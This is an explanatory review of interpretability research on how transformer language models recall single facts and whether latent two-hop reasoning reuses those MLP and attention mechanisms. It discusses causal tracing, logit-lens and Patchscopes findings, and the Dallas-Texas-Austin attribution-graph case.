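# Whether the second hop of latent two-hop reasoning reuses ordinary single-fact recall

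## How does a language model recall one fact about a named subject?

Latent two-hop reasoning is the ability of a language model to answer a question that chains two facts without writing down the intermediate answer. Given "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model may answer "Yoko Ono", although the prompt never names John Lennon, who connects the song to her. The same model can also complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", which does name him. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have found reasons to doubt that the step from Lennon to Ono is the same in both cases, with the same parts of the network drawing on the same stored fact. Their experiments rely on an account of the simpler case, in which a model recalls one fact about a subject named in the prompt. The core of that account dates from 2022 and 2023.

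### Positions, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers: 12 in GPT-2 small, 32 in Llama 2 7B, 48 in GPT-2 XL. At every token position each layer does two jobs. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; some authors call it the feed-forward layer) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Both add to it, so that the vector h at position i after layer l is

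hᵢˡ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + mᵢˡ

with a for the attention output and m for the MLP output. The usual name for this running sum is the residual stream. After the top layer the model turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

In this design, information moves only from earlier to later positions in the text and from lower to higher layers. In "The spouse of John Lennon is", the vector at "Lennon" can draw on "The spouse of John" but not on "is". In "John Lennon's spouse is", the vector at "Lennon" cannot depend on which fact the prompt asks for, because "spouse" comes later. Similarly, layer 20 can use the output of layer 5, but not the reverse.

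Most accounts place a large part of a model's factual knowledge in the MLP layers. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, write the output of such a layer as a weighted sum of stored vectors, a form that other researchers had worked out some years earlier:

m = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_N v_N, where cₙ = σ(kₙ · x)

Here x is the incoming vector, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and training has fixed the vectors kₙ and vₙ. Each kₙ works as a key: the better x matches it, the more of the value vₙ goes into the output. A layer can hold a fact by mapping an input that resembles "John Lennon" to an output that points towards "Yoko Ono". It can recall the fact only if an input that matches the key is present when the layer runs.

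### Tools for reading and intervening

Researchers study these vectors by reading or changing them. The logit lens stops the computation early and applies the model's final conversion step to a vector from a middle layer, which gives a list of high-scoring words (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024, *Summing Up The Facts*). Patchscopes, which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, inserts the vector into a second prompt designed to make the model name or describe what the vector represents. Activation patching replaces a vector in one run with the vector from the same place in another run, such as one about Paul McCartney. If the answer shifts toward the other run's answer, the vector carried something that the answer depends on. Attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another across a band of layers, and the drop in the right answer's probability shows how much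 the answer depended on that connection.

Tools for reading a model's vectors can miss information, so if one fails to find "John Lennon" in a vector, that is weak evidence that the vector has nothing to do with him. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, applied the logit lens to the output of one deep MLP layer in GPT-2 small as the model completed prompts like "The capital of France is". The lens gave both the country and the capital a probability of zero, yet adding that output to the residual stream put the capital ahead of the country. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, used Patchscopes on the vectors that Llama 3.1 8B needs to answer factual questions. They recovered the entity's full name in only 12.9% of cases, although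 the model answered correctly in all of them.

### Enrichment and extraction

In the standard account, a model completes "The spouse of John Lennon is" in three steps. In the first, called enrichment, lower MLP layers add stored information about Lennon, such as the Beatles, Liverpool and Yoko Ono, at "Lennon", the last token of his name. Meanwhile, attention carries the relation, "spouse", to the final token, "is". In the last step, called attribute extraction, attention heads in higher layers attend from "is" to "Lennon" and pick out the attribute that fits the relation.

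Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. In the clean run they left the prompt unchanged, for instance "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct continuation is "Seattle". In the corrupted run they added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third run they kept the noise but restored one vector from the clean run, at a single position and layer, and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

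Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt, just before the prediction, recovered much of the correct answer's lost probability, as expected. Restoring middle-layer vectors at the last token of the subject's name also recovered much of it, with a single vector at layer 15 recovering 8.7 percentage points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP contributions at that token, the gain peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that the middle MLP layers take in the subject and output its remembered properties, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact equally well.

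Causal tracing shows which vectors are enough to restore an answer, but it reveals less about how the answer gets from the name to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this using attention knockout, which here blocks the final position from attending to chosen words. The tests used about 1,200 queries that GPT-2 answers correctly, and about as many for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect came from lower layers. So the relation reaches the final position first, and the subject's information follows. The order was the same whether the relation came before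 or after the subject in the prompt.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to tell which of five relations a text expresses, using only what the attention heads add to the residual stream just before the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers were right 91% of the time. Accuracy fell to 65% when they used only the part that came from the subject's last token. Much of the information about the relation evidently comes from words other than the subject's name.

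Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the subject's vector holds by the time the final position reads it. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Across all subjects, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. They then set the MLP outputs at the subject's position to zero for ten consecutive layers. Doing this early in the network cut the share of related words by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. Appearing in a Wikipedia passage is a loose test of whether a word is a stored attribute, and they acknowledge that the logit lens is unreliable in low layers. But neither weakness would easily produce such a large gap between MLP and attention.

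At the final position, by contrast, attention contributed more than the MLPs. In 68.2% of queries, at least one layer's attention output had the eventual answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads did more than copy a ready answer. Extraction also depended on enrichment, falling by as much as half when the heads received less processed vectors from early layers. Attention heads also store some facts themselves. In 30% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, some head held the link from subject to answer in its own weights.

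### From three steps to four

The upper MLP layers play little part in Geva and colleagues' account of recall, but a larger part in the four-stage account of Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues derived the four stages by tracing 889 queries, such as "Mozart's mother is", through Llama 2 7B with a method they call logit flow. The method scores each stored vector by how much adding it raises the log probability of the answer, then finds the MLP vectors in lower layers that most strongly activate the important attention components.

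| Stage | Token position | Main components | Layers in Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity subject enrichment | subject | MLP | about 7–20 |
| Entity attribute extraction | subject | attention | about 7–20 |
| Relation subject enrichment | relation and final | MLP | about 20–31 |
| Relation attribute extraction | relation and final | attention and MLP | about 20–31 |

The first two stages supply general features of the entity, and the last two combine those features with the relation to give a particular answer. The work is divided this way because the vector at "Mozart" is identical in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is", so it cannot favour Maria over Leopold. Yu and colleagues checked this by comparing the two parents' scores at each layer. The difference stayed small at "Mozart" in every layer, but grew sharply from about layer 19 or 20 at the relation and final positions.

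On this view, a fact like Lennon's marriage is stored in two parts. Lower layers link Lennon to a set of his features, and upper layers link those features, together with "spouse", to Yoko Ono. A lookup that begins halfway up the network would still have the upper-layer links ahead of it but would have passed much of the lower-layer ones.

### Where the account is unsettled

The role of the deep MLP layers is in dispute. Lv and colleagues describe the model as applying something like a function, get_capital(X), at the final position. In GPT-2 small, two attention heads in layers 9 and 10 move the country's name there, and the MLP of layer 10 then shifts the residual stream away from "France" and towards "Paris". An ordinary question about a named subject therefore involves a lookup in a deep layer at the end of the prompt. The roles of the heads and the MLP overlap, since one of the two heads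 already maps some countries to their capitals. The main test used only 15 countries, though Lv and colleagues report that the mechanism generally holds for a second task and in models up to Llama 2 7B.

Chughtai and colleagues found something different, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b. The MLP layers at the final position raised the scores of many answers of the right type, such as many countries for a question about a country, without favouring the correct one. The correct answer scored highest because several weak contributions added up. Some heads, which they call subject heads, draw attributes from the name whatever the question is. One of them raises the score of "basketball" even for "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of many answers of its type, and mixed heads do both. "Italy" scores highest for the Colosseum because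 it is both associated with the Colosseum and a country.

These two pictures of the MLP layers are hard to reconcile because the models and scoring methods differ, and Chughtai and colleagues used a small set of handwritten prompts. The results of Yu and colleagues in Llama 2 7B favour the view that deep MLP layers hold specific answers. The evidence that the contributions add up is stronger. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) also found this for prompts that include a year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The year affected the answer by two routes. In one, it altered the vector at the player's name. In the other, information about the year reached the final position directly, and upper MLP layers turned it into a preference for the right club. For most queries,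 both routes contributed and their effects summed.

The first of those routes also suggests that the four stages are not fully separate. When Niwa and colleagues moved the vector at a player's name from a run with one year into a run with another, the answer shifted towards the club of the first year, while the scores of the player's other clubs barely changed. So the enriched vector depends on the words before the name. Yu and colleagues put the relation after the name, where it cannot affect that vector. In "The spouse of John Lennon is", however, "spouse" comes before the name, so the model may already favour Ono at "Lennon".

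Enrichment has turned out to be less orderly than the early papers suggested. Hochman and colleagues tested how much processing the subject's vector needs before the model can answer. They froze the vector at a given layer, so that every higher layer received the same copy, and looked for the lowest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.61 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7.97 in Qwen3 8B. They then searched for unnecessary layers below that point by feeding them vectors from a prompt about a different entity. The remaining path had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial token vector. A third of the paths in Llama and more than three quarters of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. Roughly four facts in five also had a second working path, which was longer and deeper and ended on average near layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in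 Qwen. Hochman and colleagues call the idea that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

The average of 4.61 and the range of 7 to 20 that Yu and colleagues give need not conflict, because they measure different things in different models. The average marks the point after which the subject's vector needs no further change, and attention heads in much later layers can still read the result. The range covers the layers whose stored vectors contribute most to the answer. For two-hop questions, the backup paths may matter more than the exact numbers, because they let deeper layers do some of the enrichment when an experimenter forces them to. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether a model ever uses those paths in a normal run.

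The balance between MLP and attention may also depend on the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the older experiments on 17 models. GPT and most Llama models behaved as expected. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring the early attention outputs at the subject's last token also had a large effect. But their tests did not all agree. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, cutting out the attention layer that seemed most important removed only 8% of the effect, while the same cut in the MLP removed 84%. Setting attention outputs to zero across five layers did substantial harm. Choe and colleagues gave that result more weight and concluded that early attention layers in Qwen store facts. However, early attention also brings the parts of a name together. Without it, the vector at "Lennon" would lack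 "John", so zeroing attention could do some harm even if the MLP layers stored every fact. This would not explain why the same treatment harms GPT models less.

### The two-hop question

A two-hop question chains two facts of the kind discussed so far. If each fact is written as a triple of subject, relation and answer, the question depends on (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3) but mentions only e1, r1 and r2. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the triples are (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). John Lennon is e2, the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first fact and the subject of the second. The first hop is the lookup from Imagine to Lennon, and the second hop is the lookup from Lennon to Ono. The reasoning is latent if the model does both hops internally, without writing out an intermediate step. The comparison case is single-fact recall,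 with a prompt such as "The spouse of John Lennon is". The source position is the last token of e1's name, here "Imagine", and the final position is the last token of the prompt, here "is", where the model predicts the answer.

When Yu and colleagues asked the second-hop facts in their data set as separate questions that named e2, they found the same four stages as before. Those stages begin when the lower MLP layers enrich the subject's token, but the two-hop prompt contains no "Lennon" token. The model therefore has to retrieve anything it has stored about him at some other position, after it has identified him. In practice, the second hop tends to resolve late and at the final position.

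The word order of a question determines which parts of it the vector at each position can use. In the running example, both relations come before "Imagine", so the vector there can use the whole question. Yu and colleagues use the reverse order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the vector at "Mozart" cannot use either relation and the vector at "mother" cannot use "spouse". They expect this order to be harder for a model. A result about where the second hop takes place in one order may not hold for the other.

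## What would count as reuse, and is there a second lookup at all?

A model that completes both "The spouse of John Lennon is" and "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" could be reusing single-fact recall in several senses, and evidence for one sense doesn't necessarily establish the others. It may also not be reusing recall at all. Plenty of text mentions the song and Ono together, so the model may have learned a direct link between them that lets it answer the two-hop question without looking up Lennon's spouse.

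### Four senses of reuse

| Sense | Claim | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Same operation | Both runs enrich a vector that represents Lennon and then extract his spouse | The same steps occur in both runs, possibly in different layers |
| Same weights | The same MLP neurons and attention heads do the work | Disabling a component that single-fact recall needs also damages the second hop |
| Same stored copy | Both runs take the link from Lennon to Ono from one place in the weights | Changing the link in that place changes both answers |
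| Interchangeable inputs | The internal vector for Lennon works wherever the vector for his written name would | Swapping one vector for the other still gives "Yoko Ono" |

The claim about the operation is the weakest, because a model could enrich and extract twice using separate sets of components. Similarly, two offices with their own copies of the same phone book look up numbers the same way, but correcting one copy doesn't change the other.

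A model could also use the same weights for both questions without using the same stored copy of the fact. The same attention heads might pick out spouses in both cases, while the MLP layers store the link from Lennon to Ono twice, in a lower layer for the written name and in a higher one for the inferred performer. But if both questions use the same copy, they must also share the weights that store it. Both kinds of sharing can be partial. Hochman and colleagues found backup paths for most facts, so a model might draw on several copies at once and share only some of them between the two questions.

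Interchangeability concerns what the weights can do, which may differ from what they do in a normal run. An experimenter can take the vector for Lennon that forms halfway up the network and insert it near the bottom, where the model could never have put it. If the model then outputs "Yoko Ono", the lower layers can process such a vector, but this doesn't show that they ever receive one when the model answers a two-hop question unaided. A failed swap is also ambiguous, because the vector at "Imagine" carries information about the song along with whatever it holds about Lennon, and the information about the song could spoil the result.

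### Why layer order matters

Unlike a computer program, a standard transformer cannot call a function and then call it again on the result within a single pass. This is because each layer has its own weights and runs once, in a fixed order.

Suppose that single-fact recall enriches a named subject in layers a to b, and that in the two-hop run the bridge entity becomes available after layer m. Layers 1 to m have by then finished their work without it. Moving the bridge to another token position does not help. An attention head in layer m + 1 can copy it there, but layers 1 to m have already run at that position too. So the only enrichment layers that the second hop can reuse are

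max(a, m + 1), …, b

and there are none if m is as large as b. In an imaginary model that enriches subjects in layers 5 to 16, a bridge that is ready after layer 4 could go through all twelve of them. One that is ready after layer 10 could go through six, and one that is ready after layer 16 through none.

If a model answers correctly when few or no enrichment layers remain after the first hop, it must be getting the fact from somewhere else, such as a second copy in higher layers or an attention head that stores the link. It would then perform the same operation with different weights. Any account in which one module activates twice, as Eden Biran and colleagues proposed in 2024, requires the first hop to finish while enough enrichment layers remain. This constraint disappears once the model writes out "John Lennon", because the name is then part of the input and passes through every layer.

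The formula gives an upper bound, because a remaining layer is useful only if the incoming vector matches its keys, which it may not. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, compared the inputs to MLP layers in GPT-J 6B and found them much less similar across layers than within a layer. They suggest that the layers represent information in mismatched ways. So at layer 12, a vector that has only just come to represent Lennon may be quite unlike the vector of a written "Lennon", which has had twelve layers of processing.

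The value of m is also blurry in practice, since a vector can come to represent Lennon gradually over several layers. Still, extraction happens in later layers than enrichment, so more of the extraction machinery is still ahead when the bridge appears. If a model shares only part of its recall machinery between the two questions, it is more likely to share the later part.

### Two routes from the bridge to the answer

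The second hop's token position also affects how much of ordinary recall it can use. The hop may happen in place: the vector at "Imagine" comes to represent Lennon, further MLP layers add his attributes there, and attention heads at "is" pick out the spouse. The song's position then serves as the missing "Lennon" token, and the second hop resembles ordinary enrichment that starts in a later layer.

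In the alternative, a transfer route, attention carries Lennon's identity from "Imagine" to "is", and the upper layers at the final position turn it into "Yoko Ono". This takes an extra attention step before the second lookup can begin, so m is larger. But Lv and colleagues and Yu and colleagues describe recall for a named subject as ending with a deep lookup at the final position. If they are right, a model could reuse that lookup for Lennon long after the lower enrichment layers have run.

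*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes what looks like the transfer route in a transformer trained on two-hop questions. In logit-lens readings, the bridge entity appeared at the first relation's position by layer 5. Above that layer, at the second relation's position, the score of the relation's own token fell while the score of the final answer rose. This suggests that the upper layers carry out the second hop at that position, but logit-lens readings alone cannot show that those layers use the bridge.

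Word order probably affects which route is more likely. In the running example, both relations come before "Imagine", so the in-place route could favour Ono at "Imagine" itself, before the final position reads anything. It could not do so if the second relation came last.

### Does the answer depend on the bridge?

The best-known evidence for a real second lookup comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might infer the bridge entity, Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

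They trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers with 30 million features, units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They then drew an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to the answer and through which other features. One path ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". A shortcut that bypassed Texas also contributed to the answer.

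Because the graph describes the replacement model, they tested its predictions in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that favour naming some capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that favour naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. To swap the bridge, they took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, though some needed a stronger intervention when the new place was not a US state.

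The swap is strong evidence that the model looks up a capital from an internal representation of a state, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain the answer "Sacramento". It is weaker evidence that the step from Texas to Austin uses the same components as single-fact recall. Testing that would require tracing "The capital of Texas is" as well and comparing the two traces. The replacement model copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so it does not show which heads are involved. The example is also one where the method worked, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

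Researchers have found the same pattern in other models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations including Google DeepMind, report that Gemma 2 2B also activates Texas features and then Austin features, again with shortcut paths that run straight from Dallas. They call attribution graphs "execution traces", meaning that each graph shows how a model handles one prompt and cannot directly show how it stores facts in general.

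Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reproduced the Dallas case using individual MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of replacement features, which brings the evidence closer to the question of shared weights. Their method identified 257 neurons that mattered for the answer, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. In the model's layers, numbered 0 to 31, the Texas neurons were in layers 6 and 21, the neurons that promote naming a capital were in layers 17 to 23, and those that promote "Austin" were in layers 30 and 31. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one.

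One neuron in layer 23 responds to the word "is" in phrases about state capitals, according to its automatically generated description. Arora and colleagues scaled its activation up and down on 50 two-hop questions about capitals, and in most of them this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The description suggests that the neuron would also be active in a plain statement like "The capital of Texas is". If so, two-hop and single-fact recall may share its weights in the upper layers, where the layer order allows sharing. But the experiment used only two-hop questions, and a neuron that promotes capitals in general need not store the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin.

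We can't tell from single cases like Dallas how often a second lookup happens. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of each hop across 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, using three sizes of Llama 2. For the first hop, they checked whether Stevie Wonder's logit-lens score was higher for a prompt about "the singer of 'Superstition'" than for one about "the singer of 'Thriller'". At the best layer, the score was higher in 71% of such comparisons for the 7B model and 78% for the 70B model, where chance is 50%.

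Their test of the second hop asked whether a stronger representation of Wonder makes the model treat the two-hop prompt more like the prompt that names him. They defined the similarity of the two output distributions, p₂ for the two-hop prompt and p₁ for the single-fact prompt, as

C = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

where H is the cross-entropy, so that a higher C means more similar answers. They nudged the vector x at the end of the phrase about the singer in the direction that most increases the score R of the bridge entity,

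x̂ = x + α ∇R(x)

and checked whether C began to rise as α increased from zero. It rose in 64% of cases in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B and 61% in the 70B. So larger models were better at the first hop, but the second hop did not improve.

These figures are only modestly above chance, and the test is lenient, because any increase in C counts, however small. In the 7B model the effect also peaked at layer 30, with only one layer after it, which leaves little room for enrichment followed by extraction. However, the nudge changes one layer at one position, and Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues note that a pathway spread over several layers would look weaker than it is. Whether a model uses the bridge also appears to depend heavily on the kind of question, which the averages obscure. For questions about the founder of the university a person attended, for example, the second-hop figure was above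 80% in all three models.

### Answers without a visible bridge

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tried to explain that variation. They used 18 two-step tasks, including factual recall (such as landmark to country to capital), arithmetic, and word tasks such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input. They analyzed only cases in which Llama 3 3B got both the separate steps and the combined task right. In these cases, they applied the logit lens at every position from the new input onwards and recorded how highly the intermediate result ranked.

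The model seemed to work in two ways, either computing the intermediate result first or going directly to the answer. In the antonym task, the English antonym nearly always appeared before the Spanish word, but when the model went from a film to its director's year of birth, the director almost never appeared. Across all tasks, 82% of examples showed either a very strong or a very weak sign of the intermediate result. Accuracy was only weakly related to which method the model used, so the direct method was not just a fallback for failed reasoning.

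What did predict the difference was the geometry of the model's input and output vectors. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single offset t such that

(output vector of the answer) ≈ (input vector of the question's entity) + t

They fitted t on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the fit, the less likely the intermediate result was to appear. The fit accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in Llama 3 3B, and about the same on average across the models they tested. They propose that a model treats a combined relation as a single step when training has given the relation a simple form, and composes two steps otherwise.

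This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the correlation suggests. Only 12 tasks had enough correct answers to include, and three of them were the antonym task with different target languages. When a form of Patchscopes replaced the logit lens, the figure fell from 65% to 30%. The fit may also reflect the type of answer more than the relation. Years of birth resemble one another far more than Spanish words do, so one offset will land near the right year for almost any film. Consistent with this, the geometry of the second hop alone predicted the outcome fairly well (51%), while that of the first hop did not (2%). Only the second hop shares its answers with the full task.

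A bridge could also seem to be missing because the logit lens fails to detect it. Khandelwal and Pavlick found evidence against this by moving vectors between tasks that share a first step. From a run that translated a word's antonym into German, they took the vector in which the antonym was most visible and inserted it into a run that started with a different word and translated into Spanish. This made the Spanish translation of the inserted antonym more likely. The effects of such transfers differed clearly between examples with and without a visible intermediate result, which suggests that the lens detects a real difference. But the inserted vector also raised the score of a German word, so it carried more than the antonym.

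Another reason these results may not apply to questions about Lennon and Ono is that the prompts mostly left out the relations, so the model had to infer the task from the examples. Khandelwal and Pavlick left them out to avoid steering the model towards two steps. A question that spells out "the performer of" gives the model a phrase that refers to Lennon, and the model may then compose the two facts more often.

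Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, used questions that spell out the relations, such as "The primary language spoken in the country where Machu Picchu is located is". They first sorted the questions by the model's behaviour. A question counted as a factual shortcut if the model could still answer it after they hid the entity or one of the relations. It counted as latent reasoning if it was not a shortcut, had a single right answer, and the model named the correct bridge when it reasoned in writing. Of 4,728 two-hop questions for Llama 2 7B, 1,878 qualified as shortcuts and only 328 as latent reasoning. The proportions were similar in larger and more recent models.

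They then took the vector at the last token of the entity's name and counted how many of its 1,000 highest-scoring words also appear in Wikipedia passages about the bridge entity. This share peaked at 58% for latent reasoning and 5% for shortcuts. Words related to the final answer were about equally common in both groups, at 38% and 35%. A simple rule comparing the bridge and answer figures assigned roughly nine in ten questions to the right group. Since the groups came from behaviour and the rule uses only internal vectors, this agreement is good evidence for the distinction.

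It is harder to show that the bridge information produces the answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues reduced the scores of bridge-related words in the vector, converted the result back into a vector and found that the correct answer became substantially less likely. But their definition of bridge-related words could include words that also relate to the answer, as "French" relates to both France and Paris, so part of the drop may have come from directly weakening information about the answer.

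Training can also turn a latent-reasoning question into a shortcut question. When they trained Llama 2 7B further on data that paired the first entity with the final answer more often, the bridge figure for the latent-reasoning questions dropped from 58% to 27%, while the answer figure barely changed. So the absence of a second lookup can depend on the model's training data, not only on the question. The song "Imagine" and Yoko Ono would be an obvious pair for such a shortcut.

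### Answers that appear before the bridge

A second lookup has to come after the first. Liu and colleagues tested whether it does, using Patchscopes on questions of two to four hops from the MQuAKE data set. They restricted the main analysis to questions where the model knew every fact and gave the right final answer. For each entity, they recorded the lowest layer at which Patchscopes produced its name. The results for Llama 3 8B were as follows.

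| Hops in the question | First bridge at the source position (average layer) | Final answer at the final position (average layer) | Questions in which the answer appears before the first bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% |

On average, the answer to a two-hop question appeared well after the bridge, as the simple picture requires. In three-hop questions, the answer appeared after the first bridge entity but before the second, which appeared at layer 7.41 on average. In four-hop questions, the answer appeared before the first bridge. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and report that it does not occur in two-hop questions. That is true of the averages, but their count of individual questions shows that the answer appeared before the bridge in more than a third of the two-hop cases where both could be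 decoded.

They explain the pattern as a kind of probabilistic recall. The words of a long question make certain answers likely from the start, without the model having worked through each step, and this early signal influences the final choice somewhat as intuition does. A genuine chain of lookups would be unlikely to finish in fewer layers when it has more steps, so some form of early guess is a natural explanation.

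These results are limited evidence about the second hop for two reasons. First, the layer where a name first appears is a fragile measure, because one lucky output from a low layer is enough to set it. The inversion for four-hop questions did survive when Liu and colleagues filtered out outputs that had little to do with the question. Second, Patchscopes can miss a bridge that is present, as Hochman and colleagues found for named entities, so the answer can become readable before the bridge even if the bridge was there first.

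The other limit is that an early guess may have little influence. Liu and colleagues found that corrupting low-layer vectors near the end of the question affected GPT-J more than corrupting the entity's position did. The effect was much smaller in Llama 3 8B, yet that is the model with the clear inversion in four-hop questions. Its early guesses are easy to read but seem to contribute fairly little to the answer, so a slower lookup through the bridge remains possible.

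### Which questions can test reuse

The question of reuse arises only when a model uses the bridge to look something up. That rules out most of the shortcut questions, and probably Khandelwal and Pavlick's questions about films and birth years. On such questions, changing the second-hop fact could leave the answer the same, but that would not show that the model keeps a separate copy of the fact for two-hop use. Four-hop questions are also a poor test, because the answer so often appears before the bridge.

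The useful cases are two-hop questions for which the model knows both facts and cannot guess the answer from part of the prompt. The bridge should also be detectable, and replacing it should change the answer to match. The Dallas example meets this last condition better than any other example. If the sorting by Yang, Sun and colleagues is roughly right, only about 7% of their two-hop questions meet the first two conditions for Llama 2 7B, so an average over an unfiltered data set may mostly reflect shortcuts.

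Even a good example of two-hop reasoning is unlikely to rely on the two hops alone. In both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B, the path through Texas ran alongside a direct path from Dallas. An intervention on the stored link between Texas and Austin would leave the direct path intact, so the model might still answer "Austin" even if its second hop used the same neurons and stored fact as "The capital of Texas is". An equal effect on the single-fact and two-hop answers is therefore strong evidence of reuse, while a smaller effect on the two-hop answer is compatible with either a second copy of the fact or a shortcut.

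## Does the bridge entity pass through the same MLP layers and attention heads as a named subject?

If the second hop reuses only part of single-fact recall, it is more likely to reuse the later part, given the order of the layers. Several groups have located the second hop fairly well in particular layers, neurons and heads of pretrained models, but they have rarely checked whether the model uses the same components for a named subject.

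### Removing the bridge's name

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, argue that the two kinds of recall use different MLP layers. To explain why knowledge edits often fail to carry over to two-hop questions, they studied the 28-layer GPT-J on MQuAKE questions that it could answer without being shown examples.

They began with the logit lens at the final position. Because probabilities vary between layers, they rescaled the probability p of each token j at layer l:

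Info(l, j) = (pₗ[j] − min p[j]) / (max p[j] − min p[j])

The minimum and maximum are taken over all layers, so a value of 1 marks the layer where the token is most probable, even if that probability is tiny. In two-hop questions, the bridge entity's value peaked in layers 15 to 17 and the answer's in layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the second fact's subject and asked for that fact directly, the subject's name showed no clear peak before the answer's value began to rise.

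To test whether the model uses the bridge, they removed its name from the vector h at the final position. If W is the matrix of the model's final conversion step, s = Wh gives the score of every token. They lowered the scores of the bridge's tokens to the lowest score in the vocabulary and left the other scores alone, which gave a target s*. They then looked for the change Δ that brings the vector closest to producing that target:

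h* = h + Δ, where Δ minimises ‖W(h + Δ) − s*‖²

In effect, this removes the direction that W reads as "John Lennon". In practice they used an approximation that also adds back some of the answer's direction, so that the edit does not lower the answer's score directly. They put h* in place of h, let the remaining layers run, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

effect = p(answer) − p(answer after the change)

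The answer became less likely when they did this in layers 17 to 19. Removing an unrelated token had no noticeable effect in any layer. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had already used nearly the same intervention on Llama 2 7B and OpenAlpaca-3B, and found effects in layers 15 to 20 of both. The agreement across three models is good evidence that the bridge's name reaches the final position and that later layers use it.

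Zhang and colleagues then applied the intervention to the MLP layers alone. This time they measured the answer's probability in the output of the altered MLP layer, and found that it dropped in layers 17 to 21. When they repeated the test on single-fact questions, removing the subject's name had no significant effect except in the input layer. They concluded that the model retrieves a fact about a named subject from shallow MLP layers at the subject's position, but retrieves the same fact from deeper MLP layers at the final position when it is the second hop.

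The MLP experiment is harder to interpret than the one on the whole vector. According to the paper's formula, Zhang and colleagues changed an MLP layer's output and read the answer from that same output. No computation happens between the change and the reading, so a drop would only mean that the directions for the bridge and the answer overlap. However, a caption for the single-fact test describes a change to the MLP's input. If they changed the input in both tests, the result supports their claim, because an MLP layer that received less of "Lennon" produced less of "Yoko Ono".

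### Does single-fact recall avoid the deeper layers?

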